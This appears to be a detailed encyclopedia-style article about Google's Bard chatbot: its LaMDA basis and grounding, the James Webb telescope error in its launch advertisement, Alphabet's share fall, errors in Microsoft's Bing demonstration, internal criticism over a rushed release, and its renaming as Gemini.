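# Google Bard: the 2023 launch, the telescope error and the criticism

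## What Bard was, from its announcement to its renaming as Gemini

Bard was a chatbot that Google announced on 6 February 2023, opened to the public on 21 March 2023 and renamed Gemini on 8 February 2024. It was Google's answer to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022. People remember the launch mostly for a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope in Google's first advertisement for Bard. In the same week, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. The launch also began a dispute over whether Google, which had kept similar technology from the public for nearly two years, had released Bard too early.

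### How a language model produces an answer

Bard ran on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google vice presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023) described the model to Bard's first public users as a "prediction engine". It answers a question one word at a time, choosing each word from those likely to come next. Always choosing the most likely word makes for dull writing, so the model sometimes chooses a less likely one, and the same question can get a different answer on a second try.

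The model under Bard at first was LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, which Google had unveiled in May 2021. Its builders, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, set out how it worked. They trained it on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, and the largest version had 137 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each turn of a conversation the system drafted several candidate replies, discarded those that scored badly on safety, and ranked the rest by a weighted sum:

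3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that a human rater would give the reply that label, and the sum has no term for whether the reply is true. A sensible reply fits the conversation and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. A specific reply is particular to the conversation and wouldn't fit many others equally well.

This largely explains hallucination, which is when a language model presents a false statement as fact. Training pushes the model towards text that resembles its examples, and a false sentence can resemble them as closely as a true one. Thoppilan and colleagues describe a model that is given the opening sentences of a news article and continues confidently in a brisk journalistic style, with no connection to any trustworthy source. Making the model bigger helps somewhat, perhaps because it can memorise more uncommon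 facts, but some facts, such as a person's age or the time in California, change after training ends.

In Google's own example from Bard, a request for easy indoor plants led the chatbot to give the scientific name of the ZZ plant as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. The wrong name looks like a real botanical name, so a reader who did not already know the plant would have had no reason to doubt it.

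### What grounding is meant to do

Grounding means trying to tie a model's answer to something outside the model that a reader could check. LaMDA's builders connected the model to a "toolset" of a calculator, a translator and an information retrieval system, which works much like a search engine and can return short extracts from web pages with their addresses.

LaMDA produced an answer in two stages. In the "Base" stage, it wrote a draft. In the "Research" stage, it used the conversation and the draft to produce either a query for the toolset or a finished reply for the user. The tools' results were added to the input, and the loop continued until the model replied to the user or reached a fixed limit on queries. Google trained it to do this on about 40,000 turns of conversation in which paid workers wrote search queries to check claims and edited LaMDA's replies to match what they found.

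In one of the paper's worked examples, a user asked about the work of the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA's draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is almost impossible, since Miró worked from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The Research stage sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" to the toolset twice and got back two extracts from an art collection's website, neither of which linked the two artists. The final reply replaced the claim with a statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture, and included a link to the source.

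To measure how well this worked, Thoppilan and colleagues defined groundedness as the share of replies with claims about the outside world in which an authoritative source supports those claims. Replies that make no such claim, such as "That's a great idea", are not counted. The team gave the model 784 test conversations to continue, had three workers judge each reply, and took the majority verdict. The full system scored 73.2% for groundedness, and it cited a web address 65% of the time when a claim needed one.

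With LaMDA, the best system Google had described, 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims could be matched to a source, and more than a quarter had no identifiable support. Even a claim that matches its source can be false if the source is wrong, and the LaMDA paper acknowledges that grounding "does not guarantee factual accuracy". Grounding does let a reader see where a claim came from. People with search tools still did far better than LaMDA on the same test, and the paper claimed progress only on simple questions of fact. In a separate trial, LaMDA played Mount Everest for educational purposes, and about 30% of its replies contained facts that nobody could trace to a known source.

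It is unclear how much of this machinery Bard had. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) wrote that Bard "draws on information from the web" and would use a lightweight LaMDA, a "much smaller model" that needed far less computing power. Google did not say how closely this version matched the system in the paper, and it did not publish the model's size, a description of its search step or a groundedness score. The survey *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023) points out that Google had disclosed little about how retrieval worked even in the original system. In the paper's tests, groundedness rose with model size, which gives some reason to expect a lower score for Bard's much smaller model, though the published record cannot confirm this.

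### Why Google waited, and why it stopped waiting

Google had the technology behind Bard well before it released the product. When chief executive Sundar Pichai presented LaMDA in 2021, he called it "early research" that could give nonsensical responses, VentureBeat reported. Executives turned down the research team's requests for a public demonstration. In August 2022 the company let outsiders try the model through an app named AI Test Kitchen, but only in structured scenarios, not open conversation.

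ChatGPT was then released to the public, and very many people used it. At a staff meeting about two weeks later, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, citing CNBC, reports that Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk". They worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Dean told staff that models of this kind will "make stuff up" when unsure, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. The article explains that a small startup has little to lose, whereas errors in a Google chatbot could make people lose trust in Google's search results.

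Google also had a commercial reason to hesitate. In December 2022, Grant and Metz noted in The New York Times that advertising had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before, and that people have less reason to click on an advertising link when a chatbot answers them in a few sentences. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told them that the company had "a business model issue". He was by then running a startup with a similar product, so he had an interest in making this point, but the advertising figure does not depend on his account.

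The same article first reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, which the reporters likened to pulling the fire alarm. A memo and an audio recording they obtained showed that Pichai had redirected the work of numerous groups, and that staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments had been reassigned to develop and release AI products before a conference in May. Later accounts often say Pichai declared the code red himself, which he has denied. Google also called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from running the company in 2019. They met executives to discuss its AI strategy, according to Tabahriti, in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. By the end of January 2023, one AI team had been told in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", Fortune (2023)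 reported, citing CNBC. Google would not yet confirm that a public chatbot was coming.

Microsoft's plans determined the date of Bard's announcement. Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI and building its technology into Microsoft products, and had scheduled an event for 7 February 2023 to present a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Google announced Bard on 6 February. Several news outlets and financial analysts saw the timing as an attempt to announce first. Pichai denied that it was a knee-jerk reaction and said that Google had been working deeply on AI for a long time. Google had indeed done long research, but that does not explain why it chose that day. In 2025 he spoke more frankly about the state of the product when ChatGPT appeared. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying that in a different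 world Google would probably have launched "maybe a few months down the line", and that its chatbot "still had a lot of issues at that time".

### A year of versions

When Google announced Bard on 6 February, it gave access only to trusted testers, a selected group of about 10,000 outside users. Pichai promised wider access "in the coming weeks" and said the model's small size was an advantage because Google could serve more people and collect more feedback. The sample uses in his post included the question about the James Webb Space Telescope that Bard answered incorrectly.

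Google released Bard six weeks after announcing it. At an all-hands meeting on 2 March, before the release, employees questioned Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, about the plan for AI and search. Mollman (2023) reported that they were still thinking about Bard's "demoralizing" demonstration in February. Krawczyk said that Bard was a collaborative service and should not be mistaken for a search engine.

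On 21 March Google opened a waiting list to people in the United States and the United Kingdom, despite objections from some of its staff and a negative internal risk evaluation. The page described Bard as an experiment and warned that it might display inaccurate or offensive information. Users could choose from three drafts of each answer, and Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep it on topic. Users had to check claims themselves, though a button marked "Google it" suggested search queries and opened the search engine in a new tab. Unlike Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Bard did not routinely provide footnotes with its answers.

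Pichai said on 31 March that a more capable model would replace LaMDA in Bard. In April, Bard began helping with code in more than 20 programming languages. In May, at its annual developer conference, Google moved Bard to PaLM 2, a newer language model, and extended it to 180 countries.

Bard was not initially available in any European Union country. Google planned to launch it there in June, but the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company under EU privacy law, delayed the launch by asking for an assessment of the risks to personal data. Bard launched in the EU and Brazil in July, in an update that also added dozens of languages.

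In September, Google made its largest change to how Bard handled facts. It added extensions, which connected the chatbot to the company's other products, and a button that checked an answer against Google Search. In March, users had to work out what to look up and compare the results themselves. The button did part of that comparison for them, but only after the answer was on the screen and only if they pressed it.

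On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini, a family of models that could handle images and sound as well as text, and put a specially tuned version of the mid-sized model, Gemini Pro, into Bard. Bard had now run on three different models in ten months. A judgement about Bard from that year therefore needs a date, because tests in April and December examined quite different systems.

### The renaming

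Google renamed Bard as Gemini on 8 February 2024. In *Bard becomes Gemini*, Hsiao (2024) gave the official reason, which was that Bard had always been meant as direct access to Google's models and would now take the name of the most capable family of them. She was plainer in an interview for Business Insider's *Google's AI product lead explains why the company is doing a 'clean-up'* (2024), where she said that having so many names was "really complicated for people" and that "the model is the product here". Google also renamed Duet AI, the set of AI tools in its office software, as Gemini on the same day.

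When Google renamed Bard as Gemini, it also began selling a paid tier, Gemini Advanced, which cost $19.99 a month and ran on Ultra 1.0, its largest model. It released an Android app, with iPhone access to follow through the existing Google app. It also removed the "experiment" label that had been at the top of the page since Bard's release, but continued to remind users that the chatbot would sometimes make mistakes.

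Little changed for users who did not pay. The free version ran on Pro 1.0, from the model family that had powered Bard since December. Beebom's *Google Rebrands Bard to Gemini; Debuts Ultra 1.0 Model & Android App* reported Google's assurance that all of Bard's tools and features remained.

Google did not connect the renaming to Bard's reputation. Some commentators came close to doing so, though none of them attributed it to the telescope error. Android Central's *Google rebrands Bard as Gemini* (2024) welcomed the loss of a name that "signified Google's trial-and-error period", and Business Insider wrote that the new branding made everything feel "less rushed out for the sake of chasing OpenAI's ChatGPT". In ITPro's *Google’s Gemini rebrand shows it’s not afraid to go back*, Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate said the rush of 2023 had left the industry's leading companies too little time to work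 out a clear brand. Liedtke's *Google banishes Bard chatbot for AI rebrand as Gemini* (2024), written for The Associated Press, recalled that Bard had begun as an effort to catch up with ChatGPT.

The timing also counts against the idea that Google renamed Bard to bury a damaged name. In October 2023, eight months after the error, Google was still attaching the name to new products, including "Assistant with Bard", and it had planned to sell the paid tier as "Bard Advanced". Relief at losing the name's associations may have played some part, but the record better fits the ordinary explanation that Google had too many names for one thing.

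Goldman reports that the chatbot had 650 million monthly users by October 2025. As of December 2026 it is still called Gemini, and since October paying subscribers have had a version that runs on Gemini 4 Argon.

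## The telescope error and the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's value

### One question and three answers

When Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the public could not yet try it and could judge it only by what Google showed. According to 9to5Google's *Google’s Bard unveil contains a mistake, furthering negative investor sentiment*, the announcement had only one explicit example of Bard at work. In a short animated image, a user asked which "new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope" to tell a nine-year-old about. The telescope, also called Webb or JWST, is an infrared observatory launched in December 2021.

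Bard replied with three bullet points. The first two said that Webb had spotted a number of galaxies nicknamed "green peas" in 2023, and that it had captured images of galaxies more than 13 billion years old. Howell (2023), in *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*, judged both correct. The third falsely claimed that Webb "took the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system", and added that such planets are called exoplanets. Bard ended by saying that these discoveries could "spark a child's imagination".

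Google published the image twice on 6 February, in Pichai's blog post and on its Twitter account. Many accounts misreport where or when it appeared. Howell wrote that it also appeared at a livestreamed event. Olson (2023), in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, wrote that the advertisement ran just hours before Google's live presentation in Paris, which took place on 8 February. Android Authority reported in *Google's Bard AI stumbles out of the gate, makes costly error* (2023) that Google posted it the day after Microsoft presented its new Bing, but the tweet reproduced in the article is dated 6 February. The timing matters for the share price because the false answer had been online for two days when the shares fell.

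Astronomers noticed the error before the press did. On 7 February Isabel Angelo, a doctoral student in astrophysics, tweeted that a simple Google search would have shown the claim to be wrong. The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay posted a correction the same day. Digital Trends' *Oops — Google Bard AI demo is disproven by the first search result* confirmed that a search for the first photo of an exoplanet put the right answer at the top. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, shortly before the Paris event began.

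Google did not dispute the error. A spokesperson told Reuters that it "highlights the importance of a rigourous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers. The rest of the statement repeated a sentence from Pichai's announcement, promising to combine outside feedback with internal testing. Google did not explain how the answer had got into an advertisement without anyone checking it. The tweet and its image were still online, with more than a million views, when Knight wrote about them in *Google AI chatbot Bard dishes up wrong answer in first demo*.

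### The real first picture

A telescope in Chile took the first picture of an exoplanet 17 years before Webb's launch. In April 2004, a team led by Gael Chauvin was studying nearby young stars with the Very Large Telescope of the European Southern Observatory (ESO). They found a faint red point of light beside 2M1207, a brown dwarf (an object too small to shine by nuclear fusion as a star does). The brown dwarf was more than 100 times brighter than the point, which was visible only because the telescope's adaptive optics corrected for atmospheric blurring.

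In ESO's *Is This Speck of Light an Exoplanet?* (2004), the astronomers estimated the object's mass at five times Jupiter's but called it a "Giant Planet Candidate Companion" because they could not quite rule out an unrelated object in front of or behind the brown dwarf. New images taken in February and March 2005 removed that doubt, and ESO's *Yes, it is the Image of an Exoplanet* (2005) announced that the planet, now known as 2M1207b, was gravitationally bound to its brown dwarf. Both the first picture and its confirmation came long before Webb photographed an exoplanet, and Hubble had already photographed one from space.

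### How a true sentence can become a false one

The error probably began with a true statement in a NASA post of 1 September 2022 about Webb's picture of HIP 65426 b, a gas giant. The post opens with "For the first time, astronomers have used NASA's James Webb Space Telescope", and the rest of the sentence is about photographing an exoplanet directly. This could mean that the picture was Webb's first direct image of an exoplanet or that it was the first taken by any telescope.

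| What happened "for the first time" | What the sentence then means | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers used Webb to photograph an exoplanet | Webb had not photographed an exoplanet before | Yes |
| Astronomers photographed an exoplanet | Nobody had photographed an exoplanet before, and Webb made it possible | No |

NASA meant the narrower claim about Webb. A few small changes of wording are enough to lose it:

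1. For the first time, astronomers have used Webb to take a direct image of an exoplanet.
2. Webb has taken a direct image of an exoplanet for the first time.
3. Webb has taken the first direct image of an exoplanet.
4. Webb took the very first pictures of a planet outside our solar system.

The second sentence is still ambiguous, and a generous reader would accept it. In the third, "first" describes the picture instead of the act of taking it, which leaves only the false meaning. The fourth rewords this for a child and adds "very" for emphasis. Writing "its first picture", which is true, instead of "the first picture" would have prevented the error. NASA's own headline about Webb used the phrase "Its First-Ever Direct Image".

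Bruce Macintosh, the director of the University of California Observatories, had photographed an exoplanet himself 14 years before Webb's launch. He suggested on Twitter that Google should find a better example. Kan (2023), in *No, That's Wrong*, reported that Macintosh also said NASA's "ambiguous" press releases about Webb and exoplanets might have confused the program.

The cause of Bard's error is inferred, however, because Google's statement did not give one and an outsider cannot tell whether Bard looked up the NASA post, had learned from it in training or never used it. Bard's wording is close to NASA's, but this is weak evidence because "a planet outside our solar system" is just the definition of "exoplanet". Further down the same post, NASA wrote that Hubble had taken direct images of exoplanets before, so if Bard did draw on the post, its source contained the information needed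 to avoid the error. Bard could also have produced the sentence without any single source, since it generates likely words and NASA's announcements about the new telescope reported many firsts.

A week later, Gordon (2023) made a mistake similar to Bard's in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, writing that Bard had credited Webb with being the first to discover an exoplanet and that the Very Large Telescope had really done so in 2004. Bard had written about pictures of exoplanets, which astronomers had been discovering by other methods since the 1990s.

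### Was Bard "technically" right?

TechCabal's *How to lose $100 billion in one day, the Bard way* argued that Bard's answer might not have been "technically" incorrect, because the Webb telescope had taken the first picture of one exoplanet, LHS 475 b.

NASA's *Exoplanet LHS 475 b (NIRSpec Transit Light Curve)* (2023) states that Webb "has not captured a direct image of the planet". Webb measured the brightness of the planet's star 1,158 times over almost three hours on 31 August 2022. The resulting graph shows the light dipping for about 40 minutes as the planet passed in front of the star. From the depth of the dip, astronomers worked out that the planet is 99% as wide as Earth.

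Payload's *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question* chose a better planet, HIP 65426 b. It attributed Bard's error to phrasing rather than facts because, it said, Webb had taken the first images of that planet. Webb did photograph HIP 65426 b, but astronomers had already imaged it at shorter infrared wavelengths than Webb uses when they discovered it with the Very Large Telescope in 2017.

Bard's answer would be misleading even if there were a planet that only Webb had photographed, because Bard did not name one. It wrote of "the very first pictures" of "a planet" and then defined exoplanets in general, so a nine-year-old who heard this would conclude that nobody had seen an exoplanet before Webb.

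### What happened to the shares

Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so the size of the loss can be worked out from a few published figures. *Did the Market Overreact to Google’s Bard AI Presentation?* (2023) gives a closing price of $99.37 on 8 February, down 7.68% on the day. The close on 7 February was therefore:

$99.37 ÷ (1 − 0.0768) ≈ $107.64

For the number of shares, Bove (2023), in *A robot’s $100 billion error*, reported a market value of $1.27 trillion on 8 February, when the price was around $99:

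$1.27 trillion ÷ $99 ≈ 12.8 billion shares

Each share lost $8.27 that day, a total of about $106 billion across 12.8 billion shares. This figure is slightly rough because it uses one price for Alphabet's several classes of share, but it is close to the $100 billion in the headlines. The same method gives the other figures.

| Time | Share price | Loss in market value since 7 February |
|---|---|---|
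| 7 February, close | $107.64 | none |
| 8 February, low | $98.04 | $123 billion |
| 8 February, close | $99.37 | $106 billion |
| 9 February, close | $95.01 | $162 billion |
| 10 February, close | $94.57 | $167 billion |

Some accounts say the shares fell 9% and others say 8%, because some measure to the day's low and others to the close. The figure for the low comes from Lifeboat Foundation's *Alphabet slides 9% after a report*. Olson wrote that the shares had balanced out by the end of the day, but they closed about 8% down. The mistake may come from the Reuters report, which described the shares as roughly flat in trading *after* the market closed.

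Alphabet's shares fell another 4.4% on 9 February, which took about $56 billion more off the company's value. The commonly cited $100 billion figure does not include the second day's fall.

### Did the error cost $100 billion?

The argument that the error caused the fall rests on timing. The shares closed near $108 on Tuesday 7 February. Reuters published its report on Wednesday, and by 11:26 a.m. in New York the price had fallen to $98.40. Investors traded nearly three times as many shares as usual. Gordon later wrote that a single mistake had erased billions of dollars.

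*Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, a Reuters report by Coulter and Bensinger, attributed the fall in Alphabet's value in its opening sentence to both the inaccurate advertisement and a company event that "failed to dazzle". Many retellings mention only the advertisement.

Google streamed the event live from Paris on 8 February. RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong* reported that investors who hoped to learn when Bard would become part of Google's search engine did not find out. Much of the presentation was about new features for Google's image search, maps and translation. A presenter about to give a demonstration on a phone told the audience, "We can't find the phone." Coinspeaker's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Slide 7% as Analysts Disapprove of Google AI Event* reported that analysts at the investment bank Evercore thought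 the event had offered little new information and might have contributed to the fall. They called it an early and perhaps rushed look at work that Google had been doing for years.

Google also suffered by comparison with Microsoft, which had presented its new Bing the day before, shown it extensively to journalists and given some of the public access. The Verge's James Vincent wrote that Google's features "pale in comparison", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google’s Bard Flubs Answer in Marketing Materials*. Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% on 8 February before giving up some of the gain, according to iTnews Asia's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's Bard makes mistake in ad*. The rise is consistent with investors moving money from the company they thought was behind to the one they thought was ahead.

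Few investors follow astronomers on Twitter, and most first heard of the error from the Reuters report. The error could therefore still have caused the fall, even though the share price had held up after the error became public on Monday and astronomers corrected it on Tuesday.

The telescope error explains the second day's fall less well than the first. Investors had already heard about it by 9 February, and they kept selling. Doubts about Google's position in search would explain both falls. The false claim about an exoplanet would not itself reduce advertising revenue, so it could only have moved the price by adding to those doubts. The Paris event and the new Bing were adding to them at the same time.

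In an event study, economists estimate how a share would have moved with the rest of the market, subtract that from its actual movement and attribute the remainder to the event. They cannot use daily prices to separate the effect of the error from that of the presentation, because both reached investors on 8 February. Minute-by-minute prices might make this possible if the Reuters report and the start of the presentation were far enough apart. The press reports that made the $100 billion figure famous contain no such test. The error very likely contributed to the fall, but the evidence does not show how much of the $106 billion loss it caused, and calling it a $100 billion mistake assumes that it caused the whole loss.

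### The errors nobody noticed in Microsoft's demonstration

Microsoft's presentation on 7 February contained more errors than Google's advertisement. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, reviewed the recorded demonstration and published his findings in dkb.blog's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). The worst part was Bing's summary of a quarterly report from the clothing company Gap. It gave the adjusted operating margin, the share of sales left as profit after running costs, as 5.9% instead of 3.9%, and adjusted earnings per share as $0.42 instead of $0.71. Neither incorrect figure appears anywhere in the report. The summary also gave Gap's sales forecast as low double-digit percentage growth, when Gap expected sales to fall.

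Brereton was less sure about one of his examples. Bing had criticised a handheld vacuum cleaner for its short cord, but the model in the article it cited is cordless. He later added a note that a corded version exists under the same name, so Bing may have mixed up two real products.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) checked both companies' demonstrations in *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* They found that half of the figures were wrong in a table where Bing compared the clothing companies Gap and Lululemon. Bing had also listed the Japanese rock singer Gackt among Japan's top poets. In 12 other examples that Microsoft had published, they counted at least 21 places where Bing's text had no basis in the sources it cited. They also found a second doubtful answer from Bard, about the months when the constellation Orion is visible, but Google had shown too little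 of Bard for them to check much.

Gordon reported the Bing errors on 15 February, eight days after the demonstration. Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during a preview and that feedback would help it improve the system, which is close to what Google had told Reuters.

The errors were received differently partly because Bard's was easier to find. Anyone could check Bard's claim with one search, and astronomers already knew the answer. To catch Bing's errors, someone had to compare its numbers with Gap's accounts line by line. Nobody had reported those errors by 8 February, so investors could not react to them that day. The comparison therefore does not prove that Bard's error was harmless to Alphabet, but it does show that investors were not comparing the accuracy of the two products. They knew of one mistake by Google and none by Microsoft, which fitted what many of them already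 feared about Google's position.

### The recovery

Alphabet's shares had recovered by the middle of May 2023. At its annual developer conference on 10 May, Google presented a more conversational version of its search engine and opened Bard to many more countries. By 16 May the shares had risen 12% and added $160 billion in market value, according to Wittenstein (2023), in *Alphabet defies its doubters and adds $115 billion in value*. That is almost exactly what they had lost on 8 and 9 February. Wittenstein also reported that an investment fund's holding of just over 10 million shares was worth about $1.2 billion, which implies a price near $120, well above the $107.64 before the fall.

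Jason Benowitz, a portfolio manager, told Wittenstein that investors had been asking whether AI would make Alphabet "a winner or loser", and that the conference put it more firmly among the winners. But an analyst at Loop Capital lowered his rating of the shares that week because he expected worries about AI to keep holding down their price.

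## Was Bard released too early?

The dispute over Bard's timing concerns two dates, the announcement on 6 February 2023 and the release on 21 March. The best-known complaints from Google staff date from the week of the announcement, when almost nobody outside the company could use Bard. Most of the evidence about whether it was ready on 21 March comes from two press investigations published that April.

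### The case that Google put speed before safety

Google employees post jokes and captioned pictures on an internal forum called Memegen. In the days after the announcement, CNBC viewed posts there that called it "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley", according to Slashdot's *Google Employees Criticize CEO For 'Rushed, Botched' Announcement of GPT Competitor Bard*. One post, quoted in Computing's *Google employees criticise Sundar Pichai over bungled launch of Bard*, said that "rushing Bard to market in a panic" had confirmed the market's fears about Google. Another proposed giving Pichai and the rest of the leadership the lowest staff appraisal grade.

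The posts show how embarrassed and angry people were, but they are weak evidence about safety. Some of the anger was about the layoffs of January 2023, when Google and its parent company cut about 12,000 jobs, and one post complained of Bard and the layoffs in the same sentence. The posts also came six weeks before the release. Elias (2023) reported in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting that Bard A.I. isn't* that Krawczyk answered a question about the failed launch at the 2 March staff meeting by saying "Bard has not launched". Pichai added that he had published the February post because news could leak once outsiders had access.

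The more serious evidence comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Insurance Journal published it in full as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google had asked employees to test Bard shortly before the release, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash. A third said that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee had written in a note to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

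Bloomberg also reported on a December 2022 meeting led by Jen Gennai, the head of Google's responsible innovation group, which checks products against the company's AI principles. Google scores its products' readiness in several categories. Gennai said child safety still had to reach 100%, but on "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" instead of 99%. Nobody has published what these percentages measure, so they can't be used to work out how often Bard's answers were biased. But the remark shows that Gennai, who was in charge of the reviews, was prepared to accept a lower score for the sake of speed.

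In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. The report, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, adds that her group had already documented several dangers of chatbots, including false information, harm to users who become emotionally attached to them, and mass harassment online.

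The Times had reported in January on an internal presentation about a fast-track review called the "Green Lane". Under it, Google pressed the employees who check that its technology is fair and ethical to approve products faster. Google also planned to let development teams do some reviews themselves and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and although he was a competitor, it is hard to read the word any other way.

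Some critics thought the problem predated Bard. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021, then promised to double the number of people working on AI ethics. In January 2023, Google's layoffs cut at least three people from the responsible AI team, including its head of governance. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who now runs the Signal Foundation, told Bloomberg that ethics would not work in a company unless it came before profit and growth.

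Jacob Devlin, an AI researcher, left Google for OpenAI after warning Pichai that the Bard team seemed to be training the model on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people post them. The Information, which broke the story, had one source with first-hand knowledge and another who had heard about it from others, according to News Central TV's *Google Accused by Ex-Employee of Stealing OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Bard*. Thurrott reported that some employees thought using the conversations would violate OpenAI's terms of service.

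Google's spokesperson Chris Pappas replied that "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT". According to The Verge, he would not say whether it ever had been. 9to5Google noted that The Information had also reported that Google stopped using such data after Devlin's warning, so the report and Google's denial could both be true. If Devlin was right, the episode is a sign of haste, but it has little bearing on whether Bard was safe to use.

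### Google's defence

Google did not claim that Bard was reliable. "Things will go wrong," Pichai wrote to employees on the day of the release, in a memo that Newsio (2023) reproduces from CNBC. He argued that Google needed public feedback to improve the product and had taken a responsible approach to getting it. In February he had asked employees to spend two to four hours each on a "pressure test" of Bard, CMSWire reported, and managers asked them to rewrite its bad answers. By 21 March, some 80,000 employees and the 10,000 trusted testers had helped to test it. Google then opened Bard to members of the public in two countries through a waiting list.

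A large number of testers does not prove that the testing was good, and Google has not published how many faults they found or how many it fixed. But the plane and scuba answers came out of this testing, and testing is meant to find such answers. They are evidence that Bard was released too early only if it was still giving them on 21 March, and Bloomberg's article does not establish that.

Pichai also said that Google had deliberately chosen a small model. In Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast interview ten days after the release, he compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. He did not want to release a more capable model before Google was sure it could handle one. This was a precaution against some kinds of misuse, but it was less help with false statements, since smaller versions of LaMDA had done worse on groundedness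 in Google's own tests.

Gennai disputed the account of the risk evaluation. She told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". Because Bard was an experiment, she said, it was not the reviewers' place to say whether it should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that she had sent the expanded analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch, on condition that Google kept training the model, strengthened its guardrails and added disclaimers.

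Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Like the critics, they were anonymous, so their claims deserve the same caution. Their comparison was plausible, though, because in February Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after users reported disturbing exchanges.

Bard caused a milder embarrassment on the day of its release, when it told Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher, that it hoped a court would break up Google's "monopoly" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). A Google spokesperson said that Bard should not take sides on subjective topics, which amounts to admitting that one of its guardrails had failed.

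### The case that Google was too slow

Others thought Google's mistake was waiting so long. In 2020, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the researchers behind LaMDA, began pressing for its release. They wanted to give outside researchers access, build the chatbot into Google Assistant and offer a public demonstration. Executives refused repeatedly, at least once because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Pichai personally asked the two to stay but would not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article that Fox Business also published, as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

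Bloomberg found similar frustration among product and engineering staff, who tended to blame the company's slowness on its public commitment to ethics. A former employee said that before the code red, engineers could hardly get access to Google's most advanced models and often tried out ideas on other companies' models. In a leaked recording, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, acknowledged that competitors were saying "We've missed the A.I. boat", but replied that this was the first minute of a new game. Investors had worried that chatbots would displace Google's search engine, and Alphabet's shares were up almost 4% by midday on 21 March. One day's rise proves little, but it gives no sign that investors thought the release was premature.

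The main argument for releasing Bard when Google did is that a chatbot improves faster when the public uses it. "Products like this get better the more the people who use them," Pichai told employees on 2 March. Members of the public ask questions that testers do not think of. Many of Bard's first users, for example, wanted help with programming, which Google added in April. After the telescope error, Gaurav Gupta, a venture capitalist who invests in AI startups, told Fortune (2023) that it was hard to tell a one-off mistake from a systemic problem, and that all these models "have quirks when they are first released".

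The argument works best for faults that users can see. A programmer knows an answer was wrong when the code does not run, but a person who reads an invented fact often doesn't realize it is false and so cannot report it. The programming example is also weaker than it seems, because although users showed Google what they wanted, Pichai expected the improvement to come from replacing LaMDA with a more capable model, which Google already had and could have used before the release.

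### The missing recommendation

Bloomberg wrote that Gennai "overruled" the risk evaluation, while she said that she had escalated it. These accounts differ less than they seem to. She agrees that she changed the document, and in her published replies she does not deny removing the recommendation to block the release. She explained that reviewers of an experiment had no say in whether to proceed, which is a reason to remove that recommendation. The accounts also differ on whether she played down the risks or added to them, but she could have done both by listing more risks and rating each as less severe.

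The more important question is what the senior leaders knew. If they read an analysis without the recommendation, and nobody told them about it, then Gennai did escalate the decision, but they approved the release without knowing that the reviewers wanted to stop it. If they knew and went ahead anyway, they openly took a risk that was within their authority to take.

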